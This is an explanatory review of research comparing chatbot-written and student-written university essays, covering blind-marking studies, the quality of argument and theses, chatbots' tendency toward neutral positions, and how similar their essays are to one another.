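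The real students took their exams unsupervised, and Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some of them also submitted answers produced with AI, which the markers graded without noticing. If AI raised those students' marks, GPT-4's lead over students working alone would have been larger than reported. The researchers also consider the opposite case, in which students made a chatbot's answer worse by editing it. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it compares GPT-4 with students as they were working in the summer of 2023, with or without AI.

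### Physics essays at Durham

One way round that problem is to use student essays from before ChatGPT existed. Physicists at Durham University had such essays from a module called Physics in Society, which covers the history, philosophy and ethics of physics. Students get 48 hours to write five answers of up to 300 words each, to questions such as whether Kuhn or Popper describes physics more accurately.

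For their first attempt, in *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution*, Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues (2022) made a separate set of ten submissions with davinci-003, the model that Ellwanger used. Five markers gave them an average of 71, which is a first-class mark and the module's usual average. The best students still scored higher. But the markers had no student scripts for comparison, and the researchers compared the result with the module's past averages instead of marks for the same exam.

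The researchers also did some of the thinking. When they asked for the most important advance in natural philosophy between 1100 and 1400, the model typically chose the scientific method. They could get a different essay by naming a figure such as Thomas Aquinas and asking why his work was the most important, but a student who does this has already supplied the thesis.

The second experiment was much better. Yeadon, Agra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays*, mixed 30 student submissions from before ChatGPT's release with 30 by a late-2023 version of GPT-4. Five people with experience of the module each marked all 60 without knowing who or what had written them. The students averaged 66.9 and GPT-4 65.7. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so the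 researchers treat the two as equal. The table gives each marker's average marks.

| Marker | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.2 | 63.1 |
| 2 | 67.4 | 66.3 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| 4 | 73.3 | 72.5 |
| 5 | 66.5 | 65.3 |

All five markers gave the students about one mark more than the chatbot. But the most generous marker gave the same 60 submissions about 11 marks more than the strictest did, so a submission's degree class depended far more on who marked it than on whether a chatbot wrote it.

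The markers also disagreed about which submissions were better. Their agreement was 0.035, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. This weakens the finding that the two groups were equal, because experienced markers who can't agree on which submissions are better will tend to give two groups similar averages even when the groups differ in quality. The submissions may also have been similar in quality, since each contained five short essays and a weak one would often have been offset by a stronger one.

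The marking criteria may have helped GPT-4 as well. They cover academic content, appreciation of the underlying physics, grasp of the material, relevance to the question, and style, but don't require a thesis or references. The published marks are overall averages, so they don't show whether GPT-4 was weaker on any one criterion. GPT-4 used longer words and a slightly wider vocabulary than the students, but didn't get higher marks for it.

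As in 2022, the prompts gave GPT-4 more guidance than the exam paper gave the students. The students had to say whether there is a satisfactory interpretation of quantum mechanics. In one prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 to examine the de Broglie–Bohm theory, an alternative they had taken from the syllabus. Choosing a good angle is part of what an essay question tests, and here someone who knew the course had done it for GPT-4. It had no other help, and the researchers submitted its text unedited.

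*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* gives an almost identical result for physics essays in March 2026.

In the paper, human markers gave students' essays an average of 66.2 and AI essays an average of 66.4. The paper is about machine marking, though, so it doesn't test how well the newest models write.

### Old English at Oxford

In *ChatGPT versus human essayists*, Revell, Yeadon and colleagues (2024) chose a task from an English degree that they expected to be hard for a chatbot. First-year English students at Oxford have to write a commentary on 20 to 25 lines of medieval verse, in this case Old English from *Beowulf* and two other poems. They must explain the content and how the language works, including the alliteration and metre.

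The researchers collected 28 student commentaries from before ChatGPT's release and generated 48 with GPT-4. They excluded eight of the GPT-4 essays for being bulleted lists, discussing the wrong passage or being too similar to another essay. A student would presumably also throw away an essay on the wrong passage, so the selection is fair for testing what a cheat could hand in, but it overstates the quality of GPT-4's typical output. The Reading researchers made no such selection.

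Experienced Oxford markers gave the 40 remaining GPT-4 essays an average of about 60.5 and the student essays 63.6. Revell and colleagues correctly call the difference statistically insignificant, but that doesn't show the two were equal, because there were only 68 essays, each marked by one person. On a rough calculation from the published statistics, the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about half a mark for GPT-4 to a lead of nearly seven marks for the students.

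One marker gave two GPT-4 essays very low marks, 25 and 30. Without those marks, GPT-4's average would be about 62.2, and the gap would shrink by more than half.

These markers knew that some of the essays came from a chatbot, because they had to guess the author of each one after marking it. They were right 79% of the time, compared with 57% to 68% for the five markers at Durham. Their suspicions may have affected some marks. One GPT-4 essay mistook Beowulf's fight with Grendel for his fight with Grendel's mother, a passage that could not have come up in the exam. The marker recognised the essay as a chatbot's work and failed it, and Revell and colleagues suggest that recognising it may have contributed to the fail.

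According to the markers' comments, GPT-4 did consistently well on structure, organisation and academic tone. It did worse on close analysis, where it described the content of a passage but said little about how the poetry achieved its effects. Some of its essays correctly stated that Old English poets used alliteration, but one then quoted a phrase with no alliteration in it. Others praised "the poet's prowess", the sort of value judgement that students learn to leave out. The best student essays drew on published criticism, the culture of the period and other poems, and made original observations about individual sounds and words, none of which GPT-4's essays did.

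One marker identified every author correctly and explained clearly that the chatbot essays were vague and descriptive, but still gave them an average of 62, against 65 for the students. The gap is smaller than the comments would suggest, partly because weaker students' essays have the same faults. Essays that describe instead of analysing are common in first year and normally pass.

### Differences by level and subject

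The Open University, a British distance-learning university, ran the broadest of these tests between March and July 2024. NCFE, an awarding body for vocational qualifications, paid for the research. According to NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University*, 43 markers graded 944 scripts answering 59 questions of 17 types. The questions came from 17 disciplines and ranged from pre-university level to the third year of a degree.

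In the Open University study *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments*, a marker for each question received eight scripts, five by students and three by a chatbot, without being told the proportions. The marker graded them and noted any that seemed machine-written, then graded eight more after a short training course on recognising such scripts. The study used 354 chatbot scripts in all, far more than at Reading, though essays were only one of the 17 types.

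The chatbot answers passed on 58 of the 59 questions. The exception asked students to act as a consultant and draw up an activity plan using tools from the module. Its marking guidance was specific, and the marker applied it strictly. All 58 of the other answers could have passed without being good essays, so the result shows that chatbot answers rarely fail, a much weaker claim than the one from Reading.

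The marks were also highest on the pre-university courses and dropped with each year of the degree. An earlier Open University exercise in computing fits this pattern. Advance HE's *Assessment practices and student behaviours surrounding Generative AI* describes the exercise, in which 90 scripts from four end-of-module assessments were marked anonymously. Every ChatGPT script from the undergraduate modules passed, and all those from the introductory module earned distinctions.

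The result from Reading's third-year module is consistent with this, but 59 questions provide much better evidence than three essays. The pattern also fits the marking criteria, since a first-year essay can do well by explaining a theory correctly, while a third-year essay usually has to criticise it.

Differences between subjects are harder to establish. GPT-4 did better than the students in psychology at Reading, as well as them in physics at Durham and perhaps slightly worse in English at Oxford. These results don't show that chatbots are worse at the humanities, because the students differed as well as the subjects, and Oxford and Durham are harder to get into than Reading. GPT-4's own marks varied less than its position relative to the students. It got a low upper second at Oxford, a solid upper second at Durham, and an upper second or a first in the Reading modules where it did better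 than the students.

The Open University used one design for every subject and found that the discipline made no difference to how well the chatbot did. With only three or four questions per discipline, the study could have missed a moderate difference. One result from the humanities goes against Oxford's. In Stockholm University's *Hello GPT! Goodbye home examination?*, teachers from four humanities and social science departments marked take-home exam answers without knowing who wrote them. They gave ChatGPT's answers high passing grades and were more critical of the students' texts.

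The Open University markers, who had to give reasons for suspecting a script, made similar comments to those from Oxford. FE Week's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds* lists superficial answers and a failure to focus on the question among the typical signs of a chatbot script. Training helped the markers recognise these scripts, but it also led them to accuse many more real students, because weaker students' answers had the same features. The questions most resistant to chatbots were the activity plan and those that asked students to write for a particular audience, observe something themselves or reflect on their own work, though a chatbot could still pass most of them.

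### Newer models

All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Few studies have blind-marked university essays written by models from 2025 and 2026, and the later experiments are mostly in mathematics. *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* tested ChatGPT on the 2024–25 exams for eight first-year modules.

For *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), researchers copied GPT's answers by hand into 40 scripts and mixed them with the students' scripts. As far as the researchers know, the graders were unaware of this. All but one of the graders said they could not tell GPT's solutions from students' work, even after learning which were which. Their main difficulty was with misleading claims, which take effort to spot in a long and plausible answer. Essay graders probably face the same difficulty, but the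 marks don't carry over to essays, because a proof is either valid or not.

Chatbot results can go out of date quickly, as they did in physics. GPT-4 typically scored 40% to 50% on Durham's physics exams, well below its marks for essays. By May 2026, *When the Answer Is Free* (Yeadon, 2026) reported that AI solves the vast majority of problems a physics student meets before the end of a master's course. Essays had less room for such a jump, because GPT-4 was already close to the student average. A newer model would have to show its improvement in the 70s and 80s. Markers look for originality and critical judgement in that range, and five Durham markers could not agree even about ordinary work.

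A fair comparison is also harder now. QAA's *The perfect storm*, a report from the UK's quality agency for higher education, cites a survey in which 94% of undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% in the first survey in 2024. Researchers who want essays by unaided students must either supervise the writing or use essays from before November 2022, as the Durham and Oxford teams did. In November 2026, England's university regulator reported that students can complete many assessments to a high standard with AI (Goldbach, 2026, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*). The regulator's research drew on the views of staff and students, not blind marking.

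*More polished, not necessarily more learned* (2025) is the closest recent test of prose, though it concerns chatbot-assisted texts. Researchers from Lund University let first-year computer science students choose whether to write a two- to three-page report alone, have a chatbot revise their draft, or have a chatbot write the draft and then revise or approve it. Of the 166 students on the course, 118 took part. They rated one another's reports from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written.

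Reports that students wrote alone averaged 3.6 for being well written, and reports that began as a chatbot's draft scored about half a point higher. The chatbot-drafted reports scored slightly lower on whether the writer seemed competent and used the course's concepts correctly, but these differences were small enough to be chance. Classmates, not teachers, rated the reports, and students chose their own method, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers did not record which chatbots the students used.

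## Thesis and argument

Markers often gave chatbot essays respectable marks but criticized their arguments, as Levitsky did at Harvard when he gave one a B-. But "weak argument" can refer to several different faults, and a chatbot may be prone to only some of them.

### Four faults

An essay may have no thesis, which was one of Robin's complaints about the first answers his daughter got from ChatGPT. Or it may have a thesis that nobody would dispute, such as "social media has both benefits and drawbacks". This sentence often comes at the end of the introduction, where a thesis belongs.

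An essay can also list reasons without weighing them. Ellwanger's chatbot essay had four paragraphs with one cause of unhappiness in each, but it didn't establish which cause matters most or whether one depends on another. An essay can also mention an objection without answering it. The writer opens a paragraph with "critics argue" and reports the criticism, but neither defends the thesis nor adjusts it.

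An essay can have any of these faults without the others. For example, a writer with a bold thesis may still ignore every objection to it. A prompt that fixes one fault may therefore have no effect on the others.

### One question answered two ways

The table below shows two outlines, invented for illustration, for an essay on the question "Should Britain make voting compulsory?" The first is typical of what a bare prompt produces and resembles the sample chatbot essays in Herbold's comparison. The second starts from a thesis.

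| Part | Typical of a bare prompt | Led by a thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Voting is central to democracy, and compulsory voting has both supporters and critics | Britain should make people turn up to vote, because parties neglect the groups that vote least |
| Section 1 | Advantage: higher turnout | The problem is unequal turnout: young and poor people vote less than old and rich people |
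| Section 2 | Advantage: governments with a broader mandate | Parties write policies for likely voters; pensions and student fees serve as test cases |
| Section 3 | Disadvantage: less individual freedom | Objection: people have a right not to vote. Reply: they would only have to attend, and could leave the ballot blank |
| Section 4 | Disadvantage: more uninformed votes | Objection: automatic registration would be milder. Reply: it helps people who already want to vote and gives the others no reason to |
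| Conclusion | Both sides have merit, so the government should consider the issue carefully and invest in civic education | The case depends on the turnout gap, and would fail in a country where rich and poor vote at similar rates |
| Marker's comment | "Accurate and well organised, but should voting be compulsory or not? You never tell me whether the gain in turnout is worth the loss of freedom. 55" | "A clear claim, and you tell me what would prove it wrong. But if people can hand in a blank ballot, why would parties start courting them? 68" |

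Both writers know the objection that compulsory voting restricts freedom. The first writer includes it as one item in a list, while the second responds to it by changing the proposal from compulsory voting to compulsory attendance. The marker then finds a problem with that change, which is possible only because the second writer committed to a position.

Adding "Britain should make voting compulsory" to the first introduction would easily give the essay a thesis. But the reasons would still be a list, and the two disadvantages would become objections that the writer never answers.

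### Counting questions, asides and opinions

Two linguists, Kevin Jiang of Jilin University and Ken Hyland of the University of East Anglia, have looked for signs of argument in the wording of essays. They took 145 argumentative essays by British students from an existing collection and had GPT-4 write 145 more on the same topics, which included fox hunting, boxing, the lottery and Britain's relationship with the EU. The essays in both groups averaged a little over 500 words. One student looks forward to the completion of the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994, so at least some of the student essays are decades older than ChatGPT.

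In *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, Jiang and Hyland (2024) counted engagement markers, the words and phrases a writer uses to bring the reader into the text. A writer can ask the reader a question, address the reader as "you" or include the reader in "we". A writer can also tell the reader what to do or consider, appeal to supposedly shared knowledge, or add a personal aside, such as "(hopefully in the near future)". In *Taking a stance*, a companion paper on the same essays, Jiang and Hyland (2026) counted stance markers, which show how writers feel about a claim and how sure they are of it. These include hedges, which weaken a claim, and boosters, which strengthen it.

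| Feature | Examples | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader mentions | "we", "you" | 499 | 160 |
| Directives | "consider", "we need to" | 478 | 134 |
| Appeals to shared knowledge | "of course", "traditionally" | 124 | 93 |
| Questions | "But are we right to blame him?" | 134 | 6 |
| Personal asides | comments in brackets | 91 | 0 |
| **All engagement markers** | | **1,326** | **393** |
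| Hedges | "perhaps", "may", "would" | 1,659 | 543 |
| Boosters | "certainly", "clearly" | 771 | 222 |
| Attitude markers | "unfortunately", "important" | 251 | 122 |
| Self-mention | "I", "me" | 250 | 6 |
| **All stance markers** | | **2,931** | **893** |

For the same amount of text, the students used about three times as many markers of each kind. They asked nearly one question per essay, while GPT-4 asked six in 145 essays. They wrote "I" 243 times and GPT-4 wrote it once. (A separate breakdown of the students' reader mentions adds up to 799 instead of 499, but the higher figure would only widen the gap.)

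Jiang and Hyland have published several related papers. The abstract of *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025) describes the ChatGPT essays as coherent and logically organised, but more impersonal and closer to exposition. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) summarises five of the papers. ChatGPT relied on transitions like "moreover" and announcements like "this essay will", while the students more often rephrased a point or explicitly changed the subject.

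Hyland's findings on evidence are based on frequent three-word sequences in the essays. Many of ChatGPT's sequences were built around nouns, such as "the role of", and he thinks these describe things abstractly without adding much force to an argument. The students used more sequences built around clauses, such as "it is important to". This is weak support for a conclusion about evidence, because either kind of sequence can introduce excellent evidence or a platitude.

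All five papers also analyze the same 290 essays, so their agreement doesn't make the result much more likely to hold for another model or another set of students.

### Argument or manner?

Some of these markers do help a writer argue. A question can raise an objection that the next sentence answers, and a "perhaps" can keep a claim from going beyond the evidence. One student makes their view clear in two sentences, by asking whether we can expect a scientist to bear a burden "for the whole world" and replying that it would be unreasonable.

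Other markers can be used in place of an argument. A student in the sample writes that a change in European law-making is "obviously an infringement of our sovereignty", which asserts the point that needs defending. Jiang and Hyland classify words like "obviously" and "of course" as appeals to logical reasoning. GPT-4 used none of them in this way, and Jiang and Hyland take this as a sign that ChatGPT may be better at repeating facts than at combining ideas. But an essay can reason well without such words.

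More than a third of the students' hedges were the word "would", which they used 599 times and GPT-4 used 18 times. When a student writes that many people would lose their jobs if boxing were banned, the word marks a prediction about a policy, and thinking through a policy's consequences is part of arguing about it. Even without "would", the students hedged almost twice as often as GPT-4. GPT-4's essays were therefore not full of "may" and "perhaps", though people who complain about cautious chatbots might expect them to be. An essay can avoid taking a side without hedging, with a sentence such as "The issue is complex and multifaceted."

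Jiang and Hyland themselves warn that more engagement and stance markers don't necessarily make a better essay. The students used more of these markers than published research articles contain, but that doesn't mean they argued better than professional researchers. Jiang and Hyland suggest that inexperienced writers may have overused them. The teachers in Herbold's comparison gave GPT-4 high scores for logic even though it almost never wrote phrases such as "I think".

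The wording of an argument can still influence a marker's opinion of it. Jiang and Hyland cite interviews by the linguist Zak Lancaster in which the way students worded their stance affected how economics tutors judged their critical reasoning. GPT-4's impersonal essays might therefore get lower marks, but nobody in these studies marked them.

The counts also don't show how many of the 290 essays had a thesis. In a statement from the University of East Anglia, Hyland said that the ChatGPT essays were less persuasive and had "no strong perspective on a topic". He has read the essays and may well be right, but a count of questions and pronouns can't establish that. The prompt also gave GPT-4 little to take a position on. For one topic, Jiang and Hyland asked for 16 argumentative essays in a persuasive style "on the topic of transport", which left GPT-4 to find a question about transport before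 it could argue for an answer.

### Heavy chatbot use and neutral essays

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, looked directly at whether essays took a side. They paid 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to a control group that had to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to use however they liked.

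Abdulhai and colleagues counted 28 of the 55 writers as light users, because these writers reported that the chatbot had generated less than 40% of their text and the chat logs were consistent with this. Twelve of the 28 had refused to let it generate any. The other 27 writers were heavy users, and their texts are assisted essays, although some consist almost entirely of the chatbot's words.

Another language model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among heavy users than in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Abdulhai and colleagues show the actual shares on a graph. A rough calculation from their significance test suggests that about four in ten essays were neutral in the control group and about seven in ten among heavy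 users.

The heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group found theirs, but they were about as satisfied with them. Their essays drew more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone were more likely to argue from their own experience.

The experiment can't quite show that the chatbot talked people out of their opinions. Access to the chatbot was random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no view about money and happiness might have been more willing to let it write the essay than people with strong views. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would have avoided this problem, though including those who used the chatbot only a little would have made any effect look smaller.

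Another difficulty is that some users asked for a balanced position themselves, as in the chat logs that Abdulhai and colleagues published. For one of the sample neutral essays, the user asked for an introduction "with the thesis that you need money to a certain extent", but that money alone can't bring true happiness, and the chatbot wrote it. In another log, the user requested an objective opening, then a more subjective paragraph, and then a paragraph that did justice to both. The essay concluded that the relationship between money and happiness is "multifaceted", but the user's instructions seem to have left little room for any other conclusion.

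The first of these essays claims that money matters up to a point, which is a position, though a modest one. The thesis about Sandel that the Harvard tutors approved is also qualified, because the student accepts his worry and then limits it. A classifier that sorts essays into for, against and neutral may put a qualified thesis in the same group as an essay with no thesis. The question about money invites qualified answers, so this could have affected many of the essays, including those that people wrote alone.

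### Changes of meaning in revised essays

The second experiment avoids the problem that participants chose whether to use the chatbot. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had drafted an essay for or against the cars, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They also had the models revise the drafts without the comments.

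The five instructions ranged from correcting the grammar to finishing the essay from its first paragraph. To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. They then measured how far each essay moved between draft and revision. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions generally moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

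Abdulhai and colleagues report that chatbots changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct grammar. In their clearest example, a student concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars, since the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America is not ready. The revision dropped the student's "perhaps" and gave a reason that supports the opposite conclusion. A marker would reasonably blame the student for the contradiction.

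Errors like this matter to any student who uses a chatbot as a proofreader, but judging by the measurements, grammar corrections usually changed essays much less than the other instructions did. Without the experts' comments, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.04 to 0.05 on one of the two scales when asked to correct grammar, and by 0.24 to 0.35 when asked for what Abdulhai and colleagues call "minimal" edits. That label is misleading because the prompt for minimal edits was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so a model that rewrote the essay was following its instructions.

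The experts' comments also complicate the grammar result, because they covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that was given these comments and told to correct the grammar had conflicting requests. On the other scale, the comments roughly tripled how far Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini moved the essays. The students also had good reason to make smaller changes, since they were revising their own work and presumably wanted to keep most of it.

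Abdulhai and colleagues describe the revised essays as drifting towards support for self-driving cars, not simply towards neutrality. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a student's introduction and added that the cars present "a complex dual potential", a typically noncommittal phrase. Other revisions took a clearer side than the student had. A student who wants to keep a particular thesis has reason to check for both added hedging and a stronger stance.

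### Why chatbots sit on the fence

The simplest explanation is that nobody asked the chatbot to take a position. Prompts often name only a topic, and surveying both sides is sensible when the user might want either one. Students get the same question, but a teacher has told them what an essay is for. Jiang and Hyland told GPT-4 to write persuasively, but their prompt on transport didn't give it a claim to argue for.

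Training is another likely cause. A company whose chatbot serves people of every political opinion has an obvious reason to train it to be balanced on abortion. Training on human raters' rankings could also make it more balanced without anybody intending it, because a rater who disagrees with a bold thesis may rank the answer lower, while few raters would object to a balanced one. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly suggest that training on many people's approval may favour text that most readers find convincing, without specifically rewarding the model for preserving what one user meant.

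Hyland instead points to the model's training text. In his view, ChatGPT reproduces common patterns from many kinds of writing without adapting them to a particular reader. This could explain the lack of asides and questions to the reader, but it explains neutrality less convincingly. The internet is full of people arguing for one side, and a model that had only learned to imitate the internet would presumably take sides too.

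*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. It puts each of 212 political issues, collected from real conversations with chatbots, into 1,000 requests for help with writing, based on what real users had typed. The requests were for essays, blog posts, stories and song lyrics. Eight models from 2024 answered each request five times, and a language model classified each answer as for the issue, against it or neutral.

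In response to neutrally worded prompts, such as "write an essay about capitalism", GPT-4o mini gave mostly neutral answers on 69 of the 212 issues, including the ethics of abortion and of genetic engineering. On 111 issues, most of its answers took the same side. It wrote against racism, but it also consistently favoured reducing carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language, both of which divide Americans.

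Even the model that Abdulhai's participants used was not always neutral. Its training seems to have produced answers that were balanced on some disputes and favored one side on others. Röttger and colleagues note that a model's answers might favor same-sex marriage because its developers trained it to encourage fairness, without anyone having chosen a political side.

### Telling the chatbot what to defend

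One reply to the complaint that chatbots avoid taking a position is that the user should supply a thesis. Röttger and colleagues tested a version of this by adding a position to their requests, for example by changing "capitalism" to "capitalism being good" or "capitalism being bad". GPT-4o mini consistently wrote in favour on 167 of the 212 issues when the wording was positive, and against on 197 when it was negative. The number of issues on which it mostly stayed neutral fell from 69 to 6 with the positive wording and to none with the negative.

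The model was harder to move away from a side it already favoured. A student assigned an unpopular thesis might therefore get a weaker essay than a classmate on the other side. But for most issues, the model stopped avoiding a position once the prompt named a side.

When asked to argue one side of an issue, GPT-4o mini often added a point for the other. On 77 issues with positive wording and 86 with negative wording, most of its answers supported the requested side but mentioned something against it. Röttger and colleagues treat this as a mild failure to follow instructions, since the user hadn't asked for the other view. A teacher would probably be pleased, because a good essay has to deal with objections. Whether the model answered the objections or only mentioned them matters a great deal to a marker, but the classification doesn't distinguish between the two.

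Giving a chatbot a thesis fixes only one of the four faults. Ellwanger gave text-davinci-003 a thesis to defend and still graded its argument a D or an F. More detailed prompts improved the essays Robin's daughter got, so a careful user can probably improve the reasoning too, though the user then deserves some of the credit.

Comparable tests of newer models are scarce. The models in *IssueBench* date from November 2024 or earlier, and newer ones very probably follow an instruction to take a side at least as well. Weighing reasons and answering objections are separate skills, and the revision experiment offers only limited evidence of how well newer models do either. One student had set out the arguments for and against self-driving cars at length before concluding in favour of the cars. GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, moved the thesis into the first sentence, where most markers would want it.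 It also replaced the student's list of objections, including the profits that other industries might lose, with a remark that the technology is "imperfect".

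## Generic content and sameness between essays

Teachers who call a chatbot essay "generic" may mean that it lacks details, such as the names, dates, passages, cases and course readings that tie an argument to its subject. Or they may mean that it resembles other chatbot essays on the same question. A marker can notice missing details in a single essay, but has to read several to notice that they are alike.

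Des Fitzgerald, a professor at University College Cork, told Times Higher Education in 2024 that ChatGPT's habits become noticeable across a batch of essays, partly because certain words recur. He called the typical result "an essay with no edges" and said it did nothing technically wrong, but not much right either. Steve Fuller, a sociologist at Warwick, said that students' essays usually get a mark in the low to mid 60s if they touch on enough of what the question requires, and that ChatGPT imitates such essays well. GPT-4's average marks at Oxford and Durham were in that range.

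Both men were describing essays they had recognised as a chatbot's, so they may have missed better ones. Fitzgerald also wants universities to ban ChatGPT.

Markers in the blind comparisons had little chance to mark essays down for sameness. At Reading, GPT-4 wrote about 5% of the scripts, so most markers must have read too few of them to notice a resemblance. Before marking began, the Oxford team removed any GPT-4 essay that was too similar to another.

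### How researchers measure each fault

There is no standard measure of how much specific detail an essay contains. A reader can count the people, events and works it names, but the count doesn't show whether they are relevant.

In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), Inoshita, Omura and colleagues had GPT-5 rate essays from 1 to 5 on how often and how purposefully the writer moved between abstract claims and concrete examples. Essays by students averaged 2.84, and essays by GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, averaged 3.76. This seems to contradict the teachers, but the researchers had given GPT-5-mini the same source materials as the students, so it had specific details to use that a chatbot given only a short prompt would lack. GPT-5 may also have rated the essays by a related model too generously.

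Sameness is easier to measure. Researchers choose a way of scoring how similar two texts are, score every possible pair, and take the average. For *n* essays there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so:

average similarity = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × the sum of sim(*i*, *j*) over all pairs

Here sim(*i*, *j*) is the similarity of essays *i* and *j*. A common choice is cosine similarity, which compares the list of numbers that software produces from one text with the list it produces from the other. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the lists' lengths (the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Texts whose numbers are in the same proportions score 1.

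Suppose two numbers describe each of three essays on compulsory voting, the first measuring how much of the essay concerns turnout and the second how much concerns freedom. Essay A is (4, 3), essay B is (3, 4) and essay C is (0, 5). Treated as vectors, all three have a length of 5, which keeps the calculation short.

| Pair | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 | 0.96 |
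| A and C | (4×0 + 3×5) / 25 | 0.60 |
| B and C | (3×0 + 4×5) / 25 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | 2.36 / 3 | **0.79** |

Essay C, which ignores turnout, lowers the average. Real software uses hundreds or thousands of numbers per text, and these numbers don't have such simple meanings.

An average of this kind means little by itself. Other similarity measures, such as counting shared sequences of words, give much lower scores for the same essays, so a 0.16 in one study can't be compared with a 0.75 in another. The useful figure is the gap between chatbot and human texts on the same question, scored in the same way.

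### Why a bare prompt produces common points

A language model writes by choosing likely continuations, so on a topic such as compulsory voting it tends to make the points that most people make. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual settings also exclude the least likely continuations. An unusual point may therefore never appear, however good it is.

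Training on human preferences can narrow the range further. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 argumentative essays of around 300 words. In each session, the writers wrote one essay alone, one with plain GPT-3, and one with text-davinci-003, which had further training on human feedback. They could press a key to see five ways to continue, and the model wrote about a third of each assisted essay.

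The researchers reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much wording these shared across essays. Average similarity was 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with text-davinci-003. Only the increase with text-davinci-003 was statistically significant. That increase of 8% is small, but the writers still wrote two thirds of the text themselves, and their part was no more uniform than essays written alone.

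Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the later training mostly strengthens patterns the model already has, rather than creating the sameness. They took a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that could only predict text and trained it to answer requests. The training examples included one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. When they then asked for 100 metaphors about time, 48% compared it to a river, and the sandwich comparison did not become common. Adding a single example of a comparison the model already favoured made that comparison much more common, but it took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to do the same for the sandwich.

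The Llama and GPT-3 results don't necessarily conflict. In Padmakumar and He's study, writers asked GPT-3 to continue their own sentences, which already differed from one another, whereas Llama was given the same prompt every time. Students who paste in an essay question are closer to the Llama case, because they all send nearly the same prompt.

That prompt also contains no information about the course. A teacher who has spent a week on Australia, where voting is compulsory, will expect the essay to discuss Australia. The chatbot has only the question, so it tends to make the points that every course covers, since those are most likely to fit. A student can fix this by supplying the readings, but even a more capable model can't work out from the question alone what a particular class was taught.

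### Variety in human and chatbot essays

Chatbot essays can be only modestly more alike in wording than human essays. *Hidding the Ghostwriters* (2024) compared 100 essays on each of eight school topics, using a measure of overlapping text, and found an average similarity of 0.677 for ChatGPT's essays and 0.617 for students'. ChatGPT did repeat words from the topic more often. In one set, "technology" appeared 1.9 times per ChatGPT essay and 0.5 times per student essay.

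The difference in ideas seems to be larger. Moon and colleagues compared 1,600 American college application essays with 1,000 that GPT-5-mini wrote for the same questions. They gave an essay a high score if its content was far from the common clusters of ideas or fell between clusters. In 1,000 random draws of 120 essays from each group, the applicants' average was about one standard deviation higher. The applicants scored higher at every institution and on every question, by 0.42 to 1.66 standard deviations.

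Comparisons based on application essays probably overstate how much more alike chatbot essays are than student essays. Applicants write about their own lives, which differ, and GPT-5-mini had no personal experiences to draw on. Students who have attended the same lectures will write more similar essays when they answer a set question about Kuhn and Popper.

Moon and colleagues tested whether the variety in human essays consists largely of bad ideas that a chatbot avoids. They measured how far each of about 8,700 applicants' essays lay from GPT-5-mini's. The more distant essays scored higher for creativity (a standardised slope of 0.33, where 1 would mean that the two rose in step), and their writers had slightly better admission test scores and college grades (slopes of 0.10 and 0.05). The unusual essays were therefore not the worst ones, but a program gave the creativity scores, and nobody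 marked the essays for argument.

The same program's creativity scores had almost no connection with how far GPT-5-mini's essays were from the common clusters, so they were a poor guide to unusual ideas in those essays. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models vary the wording while making the underlying ideas more uniform. They tested this explanation on the personal statements of 372,793 applicants. It would also explain why a measure of overlapping text finds only a modest gap.

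Inoshita and colleagues compared the structure of 1,375 school essays, on either car-free cities or the American electoral college, with that of the same number generated by GPT-5-mini. The table shows the average scores GPT-5 gave the essays, out of 5, with the standard deviation in brackets. A smaller standard deviation means the essays scored more alike.

| Quality | Students | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
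| Depth of argument | 2.13 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.35) |
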